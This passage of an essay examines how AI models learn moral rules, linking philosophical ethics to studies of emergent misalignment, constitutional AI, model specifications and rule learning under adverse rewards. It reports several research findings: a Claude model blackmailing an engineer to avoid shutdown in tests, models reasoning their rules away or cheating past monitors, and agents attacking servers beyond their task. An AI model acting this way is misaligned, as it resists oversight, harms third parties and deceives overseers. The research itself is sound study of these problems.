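Suppose people condemn a lie told to cheat a customer, a lie told to escape blame and a lie told to win an election. "Never lie" fits all three judgements, but so do "never lie for your own advantage" and "never lie to people who are entitled to the truth". If people then approve of lying to a would-be murderer to protect his victim, "never lie" no longer fits. The other two rules still fit, but they give different verdicts on a doctor who lies to a patient for the patient's own good. More judgements narrow the choice without settling it. If people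 have judged 20 out of 30 yes-or-no cases, the other 10 can still be decided in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways.

A learner therefore needs some way of choosing among rules that fit. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a standard method, which penalises long rules:

score = share of judgements the rule matches − √((2*L* + *c*) ÷ 2*N*)

*N* is the number of judgements, and *c* is a constant that depends on the confidence we want (about 5.8 for 95 per cent). *L* is the rule's length in bits, which depends on the probability the learner assigned to the rule at the start. A starting probability of 1 in 32 gives a length of 5 bits, and 1 in a million gives about 20.

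In a hypothetical example, "never lie" is 5 bits long and matches 96 per cent of people's judgements, while a rule with a list of exceptions is 20 bits long and matches all of them.

| Rule | Score with 200 judgements | Score with 20,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Never lie, with listed exceptions | 0.66 | 0.97 |

A learner that weighs a rule's length against its errors will select the strict rule when it has 200 judgements, even though that rule gets eight of them wrong. With 20,000 judgements, it will select a longer rule that includes the exceptions, because the errors avoided outweigh the added length. The same pattern of human judgement can therefore lead to an absolute rule or a defeasible one, depending on how many judgements the learner has.

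The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A language model is trained on many stories in which decent people lie to murderers, so it may start out giving the exceptions a higher probability, and a rule that includes them may then be the shorter one. Qiu and colleagues, who compare their approach to reflective equilibrium, prove that the method's worst-case guarantee is best when the starting probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the judgements. They argue that a model trained on human text is the best approximation available. But the guarantee covers only how well a learner matches the judgements, so it would hold equally for a learner trained on the judgements of Nye's slaveholder.

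Developers don't calculate this score when they train a language model, so we need experiments to find out which rules a real system favours.

### A value or the feature that came with it

Delphi, a 2021 system, was an early attempt to teach a model ethics from verdicts. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that Delphi learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. Matching verdicts like these doesn't show which rule a model has learned, because several rules may produce the same verdicts.

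*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to separate the possibilities. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that watched him might conclude either that he values explanations or that he likes family doctors.

The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chooses, say, an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The researchers then swap the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose the option that avoids harm, now in informal language, or the one that promotes justice, now in formal language. Six of the eleven values in the benchmark are Ross's duties, including fidelity, reparation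 and beneficence.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta gave about 105,000 predictions. They followed the underlying value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The rate ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and giving the models more examples made almost no difference. In follow-up tests, telling them to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33 per cent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Fidelity was among the values they followed least.

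The models could usually recognise which option expressed which value when the researchers named the values. They had difficulty inferring from the examples that the user's choices depended on the value. However, a preference for formal language fits the examples just as well, and some people do care about style. People who took a related test predicted the value-based choice 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued, so their score isn't comparable with the models' score.

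The models also received the examples in a prompt rather than through training. The results therefore show which pattern these 2024 and 2025 models tend to pick out, but not what they would learn from training on thousands of comparisons.

Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that developers who want a system to be helpful, honest and harmless have in effect adopted prima facie duties, since the three can conflict. That is true of the developers' aims, but a system trained to meet them might learn to weigh honesty against harm as Ross would, or to talk about honesty in the tone people prefer.

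### Narrow training and broad changes

A model sometimes learns something much broader than its examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write computer code with security flaws. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code had no such effect.

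*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20 per cent of responses for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1. But the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

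Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that it would take a gun and look for the person. The researchers confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models, both very large, showed it in both training runs. Models also tended to learn the coding task before they changed in other ways. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the wider change and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill.

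One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would write such code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to unpleasant characters, one of which largely controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's earlier behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation and links it to how similar a question is to the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change varies across questions and is partly predictable from the model's state before fine-tuning.

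Training some models to write unsafe code also changes what they write about betrayal, which suggests that different kinds of good conduct in those models depend on something shared rather than on a list of separate rules. This makes the conduct fragile, but it doesn't show whether the rules behind it were absolute or defeasible. Bad influences can lead a person to start lying whether they believed that lying is always wrong or, like W. D. Ross, that other duties can outweigh the duty not to lie.

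### Coherent rankings

The strongest evidence that models have stable values comes from choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders and fitted a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, to each outcome. In their formula, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

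*P* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance in that utility from one occasion to the next. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. A model's choices are incoherent if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed such a cycle. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

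More recent models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings for seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. But the paper is mainly about a gap between such preferences and behaviour, so a ranking that predicts these choices well may still be a poor guide to what a model does.

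The consistency of a model's judgements also depends on how one asks for them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, £10 should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' estimates broke such rules too much for any single set of utilities to reproduce them. The estimates concern prices, not morality, but they show that a model whose choices are coherent can still give incoherent numerical estimates.

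Coherent values can also be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, though Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

A ranking of outcomes can't reveal an absolute rule about acts. Anscombe and a utilitarian can both think it better for one person to die than for five, and still disagree about whether anyone may kill the one. A model with an almost perfectly coherent ranking might act on either view.

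### Verdicts that shift

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked LLMs to judge acts in 302 dilemmas built on Gert's ten moral rules, such as whether to kill the leader of a gang to free its hostages. They then changed the descriptions by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with members of the agent's family.

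In the original versions, 19 of 22 models usually kept the rule. Most changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. Models that kept the rule more firmly at first shifted about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer open models shifted more.

These shifts are evidence that the models were not applying absolute rules in these dilemmas, because none of the changes would affect what such a rule requires. The models could still have been consistent, since on Ross's view it may be right to do more for your own child than for a stranger. The shifts after the other two changes are harder to defend, because the new wording only drew attention to benefits and suffering that were already part of the story.

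People's answers also change with the details of a dilemma. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, answers shifted by about 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the text spelled out the benefit. Most models' answers shifted most when the benefit was spelled out. A model could therefore agree with people about the original dilemmas and still differ from them when the details changed.

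Nokhiz and colleagues gave three small models four scenarios, each with three questions in the style of deontology, three in the style of utilitarianism and three in the style of virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Their tables show contradictions in 19 of the 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent. They report contradictions in up to 78 per cent of cases, but that figure comes from a single scenario under deontology, about lying to a dying mother with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

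Some of these conflicts are also doubtful. One question about the mother asks whether lying to her is morally correct, while another asks whether telling her the truth is, so different answers needn't contradict each other. In the worked example, both answers are cautious and say that it depends. The researchers count them as conflicting because one mentions motives and consequences and the other mentions an obligation to weigh honesty against harm, but a person who gave both answers would hardly be contradicting himself. The study shows that small models change their emphasis when the wording changes, but its highest figure is weak evidence about language models in general.

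Larger and more recent models seem more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten pairs of prompts, each pair presenting one scenario in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in nine or ten of the pairs, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering. With only ten pairs, the true rates of consistency could be much lower.

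Training can also make a model's moral verdicts steadier under rewording without making them more impartial. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of difficult cases before the training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But when each party to a quarrel told the story, the model sided with both narrators about 45 per cent of the time before the training and 44 per cent after it. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples worked better, reducing the rate at which it sided with both narrators to 27 per cent.

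Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked inside three small models and found that they represent questions about rules differently from questions about consequences, and that changing this internal signal changes their judgements. However, on newly worded questions, a keyword search told the two kinds apart better than the signal did. Shi concludes only that the models distinguish two ways of asking a question, not that they have a moral theory.

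### What the ratings measure

All of this assumes that the people whose choices train the models have preferences the models can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't, especially on the moral questions that matter most. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer a question they have no opinion on, and may answer it differently a few months later. Others form an opinion on the spot, so the wording and order of the options influence it, as they influenced the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. Raters may also interpret the question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean either informative or comforting.

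Ghafouri and colleagues took two sets of ratings and removed the people whose answers were least consistent. This reversed the majority view of whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people also removes their real opinions, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference was noise. They do show that a developer's choice of raters can change what a system learns to treat as harmful.

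The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent these distinctions. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the answer that permits the woman to lie to the man with the knife, which gives a score difference of about 0.4. The reward model would learn the same difference if the other 40 believed that lying is always wrong, if all 100 had weighed the lie against the danger and found it a close call, or if 80 had chosen at random and the remaining 20 had all favoured the lie.

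Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking people the same question again later, or in different words, and giving less weight to those whose answers change for no good reason. This would expose many people who chose at random. It would not distinguish someone who thinks lying is always wrong from someone who thinks the danger is slightly too small to justify this lie, since both would give the same answer every time. A developer would need to ask about a case with greater danger to tell them apart.

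## Written rules and explained reasons in AI training

Ratings of single answers don't show whether people who condemn a lie think the rule against lying is absolute or only very strong. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by writing the rule down and stating which it is. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents of this kind and use them to shape their models. Writing one raises old questions, such as whether to state one general principle or many specific ones, and whether it helps to explain them.

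### One principle or many

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe how written principles can take the place of human raters. Anthropic calls the method constitutional AI, and it begins like this:

1. Researchers collect questions that might draw bad answers from a model, for example about gaining power.
2. A model writes two answers to each question.
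3. A second model reads the question, both answers and a written principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.

The researchers then train a reward model on these estimates instead of on people's choices, and otherwise training proceeds as it does with human feedback. People don't have to judge individual answers, but the second model still has to apply the principle. Suppose the principle favours the answer that shows less desire for power, and one answer says that the assistant would gladly run a city if the citizens voted for it. The second model has to determine whether this shows a desire for power, much as someone has to decide whether a jeep mounted as a war memorial counts as a vehicle in the park.

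Kundu and colleagues used this method to compare two constitutions. One targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and survival, with four principles for each. The other was roughly "do what's best for humanity". The reward model trained on the general principle was only slightly worse than the other at detecting the five traits, though the principle mentions none of them. Paid raters judged an assistant trained with the general principle to be almost as harmless as one trained on principles against particular harms. Only the largest models could generalise this way, and detailed principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm.

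This result may be weaker evidence than it looks that everyday rules can be derived from a single principle. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and "best for humanity" may have worked mainly by drawing on that. Wertheimer similarly objected that Donagan's principle of respect yields definite rules only when people add other moral beliefs to it. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model. Nobody can read how a model interprets "best for humanity," so the public can't object to specific parts of that interpretation as it could to rules on a published list.

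Research on robots points to the same trade-off. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put rules into a model's instructions instead of training the model on them. They note that a short, general constitution relies more on the model already being well behaved. A long, prescriptive one held up better when someone had compromised the model.

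### Anthropic's case for judgement

Anthropic's first constitution was basically a list of principles, according to The Decoder. By contrast, most of the January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution*, sets out factors and priorities for Claude, the company's AI model, to weigh in reaching an overall judgement. The law professor Yuval Shany observes that many parts contain broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, and that the document separates "strong" duties from weak ones (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Much of this resembles Ross's account of moral duties.

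Anthropic argues that Claude is capable enough to rely on judgement, much as we trust experienced senior professionals to use theirs instead of following a checklist. In an accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, it adds that people can't foresee every situation, so a model that applies specific rules mechanically will sometimes apply them badly.

The comparison with professionals is fair but limited. A hospital trusts a senior surgeon partly because her colleagues have watched her operate for twenty years, and a new model has no such record. A model may also repeat the same misjudgement in thousands of conversations on the same day, whereas a surgeon's misjudgement harms one patient. How much judgement to allow depends on how often it goes wrong, as Hare saw when he distinguished ideal reasoners, whom he called archangels, from the rest of us.

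Anthropic also has a few rules, called hard constraints, that it wants Claude never to break. Fortune (2026) gives the example of never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. The company's reasons are that bright lines make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and that the stakes in these cases are especially high.

These are reasons for adopting a strict rule as a guide. They leave open whether some possible circumstances could justify breaking it, so the argument is closer to Hare's than to Kant's. Hare's kind of calculation also explains why bioweapons suit such a rule. Someone who never lies will fail to tell the rare lie that would save a life, which may be a serious loss. A model that never helps with bioweapons might miss some strange case in which it ought to help, but a single wrong exception could kill a great many people.

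Constraints like this one only forbid, so Claude could obey any number of them at once by refusing, as Finnis said of moral absolutes. But refusing might let a disaster happen, as it might for the fighter pilot on Finnis's view. Applying the constraint also takes judgement, because "how does this virus spread?" could come from a nursing student or an attacker. "Meaningful" is better than Aquinas's "undue" in one respect, since you can ask whether an answer would really help an attacker before deciding whether it is wrong to give it. But the constraint, as Fortune reports it, doesn't specify how likely an attack has to be, which is the same problem as with the two skiers.

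Anthropic tries to explain even its hard constraints, because it wants Claude to understand the reasoning and "ideally agree" with it. The constraints are meant to hold even if Claude disagrees, since otherwise anyone with a clever argument against the reasons could remove them.

### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more like a set of orders. An overview explains the company's goals and the trade-offs between them, and most of the rest consists of direct instructions to the model. The core of the document is a framework for deciding which instructions apply when several people have given them, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. For example, a business that builds a product on the model may want one thing and the customer using the product another.

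This resembles Horty's method of ranking one default above another, and it makes many conflicts easy to resolve. But it ranks instructions by who gave them, so it doesn't help when there is only one instruction. If a user asks for an honest opinion of a poem he wrote for his dying wife, the model needs the more specific principles and some judgement to weigh honesty against kindness.

OpenAI also has absolute commitments, which it calls red-line principles. Some of these bind the company, such as its promise never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. OpenAI also explains its goals in an introduction, which it wants to help resolve ambiguity in the instructions. Aquinas likewise treated the rule about returning goods by asking what it was for.

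The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, called an earlier version of the spec a "deontological chain of command" and complained that its examples were too easy. In most of them, several considerations favour the same answer, so they don't show where the line is. A casuist would agree, because casuists use easy cases only as a starting point for working towards doubtful ones.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it turns written priorities into anything like a ranking of values. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, examined the internal activity of five fairly small open models. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for help in removing a wasp nest without a professional, and usually told the model which value should come first. They calculated a number for each value from the model's internal activity,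 and used the difference between two numbers to predict which value the model would favor. When they tested the method on pairs of values whose conflicts they had not used to develop it, its average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It worked best when one of the two values was helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and less well for conflicts such as honesty against privacy. These models seem to have a common scale for whether to go along with a request or hold back, but much less of one for ranking the reasons to hold back.

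### Do reasons make a rule hold?

Anthropic expects a model to apply a rule better if it understands the rule. Most of the evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in invented situations where they could get what they wanted by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did something of this kind in 22 per cent of tests.

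The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted, but this reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When they used examples in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In the most efficient examples, a person rather than the assistant faced a moral dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice that fit the constitution. These examples worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

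Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories in which an AI behaves well. In one test this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later training that rewarded harmless answers. However, the examples with reasons came from models that had extra instructions to be honest, open and respectful of rules, which may also have affected the results. The experiments are good evidence that examples with reasons teach more than examples without them, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

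According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a document of bare rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. With the explanations, models were less likely to reinterpret a rule to excuse breaking it.

In a harsher test, Khursheed and colleagues then taught a small open model from OpenAI five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The original model didn't have the last two preferences, so the researchers could use them to check whether the training had worked. One version of the constitution gave no reasons for the rules. A second said that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, it said the model should not help anyone cause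 serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. After this training, the models nearly always chose the right cheeses and American companies.

The researchers next rewarded the models for answering dangerous requests that came in a particular disguise, which broke the rule about harm. They trained the original model, which had never learned the five rules, in the same way. Halfway through, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of disguised requests in a separate test, compared with 60 per cent for the models that had learned the rules. By the end the rates were about the same. The reasons a model had learned made little difference. Harmful answers were delayed about as long in a model whose document left out the rule about harm, so even the delay doesn't seem to have come from that rule.

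The models did differ in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models that had learned the rules first argued that the rules didn't apply. One described a home-made knife as "just a small weapon", and another wrote that a request concerned crime but not violence. The original model did this in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all.

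By the end, the models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers about as often as the original model, so these figures don't mean that learning the rules made them behave worse. Learning the rules did give them something to argue away. We also can't tell whether the excuse led to the answer or the reward produced both. The rule forbade helping with "serious harm", and the models' reasoning kept that wording but narrowed what counted as serious, just as the casuists kept the ban on usury but widened what counted as a just title to interest. Kant had this danger in mind when he said that a man who looks for exceptions at the moment of speaking is already potentially a liar.

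Models also break rules openly. Khursheed and colleagues mention two recent incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A Claude model kept attacking real targets because it had argued that they were simulated. The researchers think that rewards that conflict with a model's rules may be one cause of such behaviour, and that developers could watch for a model that argues its rules away, as long as it does so in writing. But in a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the cheats by models that had learned the rules than by the original model on one of the two programming tests. On written tasks unlike the programming, models that had learned the rules still cheated only about half as often.

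The three studies tested different things:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Examples with or without ethical reasoning | In some experiments, further training rewarded harmless answers |
| Li and colleagues | Bare rules, or the same rules with the values behind them | Tests, with no rewards for breaking the rules |
| Khursheed and colleagues | The same rules with no reason, an assigned reason or loyalty to America | Further training rewarded breaking a rule |

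Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate applying a rule to new situations from keeping it under pressure. Explaining the reasons for a rule may help with the first but not the second. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Some disagreement remains, because Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between the three documents even before they rewarded any misconduct. They used one small model and trained it once on each document, so they could have missed a modest effect. The reason they gave for the rules may matter more. Väyrynen argued that whatever explains a rule also determines its exceptions, and loyalty to America poorly explains why you shouldn't help someone make a weapon. It gives no reason to object to a harm that nobody will ever trace to an American company.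 Later training also often weakened the preference for America, which left the other rules without their supposed justification. A fairer test would use the obvious reason, that people would get hurt, which has neither defect.

### Models as judges

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI developers face a problem lawyers have long studied. A judge deciding a new case finds a pattern in the rules and earlier decisions and extends it. Similarly, an AI model extends patterns in its training data. Several patterns may fit the existing law or the training data equally well, so choosing between them requires something else, such as a view about justice.

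Caputo draws on two theories of how judges should decide cases. Ronald Dworkin thought they should look for the principles that best justify the earlier decisions as a whole, an approach Caputo connects with constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein emphasises reasoning by analogy from case to case, often among judges who agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. Jonsen and Toulmin saw members of their commission reach agreement in the same way. Some researchers now try to guide models with collections of decided cases.

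A court publishes its reasons as well as its verdict, because a verdict alone is compatible with too many rules to guide the next court. The same problem seems to explain the finding above that examples without reasons taught Claude little. Later judges can also name the precedent they rely on, or explain why it doesn't apply, and the losing side can appeal. But a training example changes a model only slightly, along with many others, and nobody can normally say afterwards which of them decided an answer. Courts also try to protect judges from improper incentives. Khursheed and colleagues did something like paying a judge each time she found that a law didn't cover the case in front of her, and a good legal education would be a weak defence against that incentive.

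### Does training revise principles?

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares AI training with Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements to each other. Developers start from messy judgements, filter them, propose principles, test these on hard cases and repeat the process. Brophy thinks constitutional AI lacks an essential part of Rawls's method because its principles are fixed. The model can interpret them flexibly, as a supreme court interprets a constitution, but it never amends them after a bad result. This is true of the method Kundu and colleagues describe, which changes the model's answers but not the principle.

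Other researchers do let cases change the rules. Sermanet and colleagues had a program write rules for robots from photographs of everyday scenes and hospital reports of injuries, and then amend the rules automatically. For one set of rules, the amendments raised agreement with people's judgements about which actions were undesirable from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Amending the rules also tended to make them more general. But the judgements stayed fixed, so if most of the people who supplied them shared a prejudice, the program would amend the rules to fit it.

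*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that its stated rules match its behaviour. The model states its rule for some kind of request, and the researchers check whether the rule predicts what it does. One model's stated rule was to refuse requests that invoke discrimination, but it wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when a user asked for one. Training can correct the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule it states. When training changed the rules, another model's success in using them to predict refusals rose from 36 to 92 per cent. When training changed the behaviour instead, failures on a standard test of harmful requests fell from 15 to 0.5 per cent.

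The method can also do both at once, minimising

*L* = *λ* × *L*(conduct) + (1 − *λ*) × *L*(stated rules),

where each term is lower when what the model does fits the rule it states. If *λ* is 1, only conduct changes, and if it is 0, only the stated rules do. The researchers choose *λ*. Someone following Rawls would decide case by case, by asking which she found less credible on reflection, and would surely keep the rule against discrimination and give up the essay. The training has no such step, and a racist who honestly announced his racism would score as well as a decent person who lived up to her principles. What a model does also isn't a considered judgement, any more than a smoker's habit shows that he approves of smoking.

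The people who write the documents do most of the revising in Rawls's sense. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company will keep revising its principles and invites comments. Anthropic gave up its list partly because it thought specific rules gave bad results in unforeseen cases, so a judgement about cases corrected a view about principles. Models may also have a small part in this, since Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models with contributing to *Claude's constitution*. But when Claude resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic kept the principle and changed the training. Whewell thought a moralist should likewise keep a moral law when conduct doesn't fit it. That was plainly right about blackmail, but it would be harder to know what to do if a model followed a principle faithfully to a conclusion its developers disliked, because either the principle or the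 developers' judgement might be wrong.

Fixed principles also have drawbacks if people's values ought to change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated a population in which everybody has an AI assistant that learns its user's values and pulls the user back towards them. When circumstances changed and the assistants were slow to adapt, people could get stuck with values that no longer suited their situation. In the simulation, though, each group's environment determines which values are best, so adapting to it counts as success by definition. Tomašev and colleagues concede that resisting a change in society is sometimes morally necessary, and an assistant that adapted to every change would make such resistance harder.
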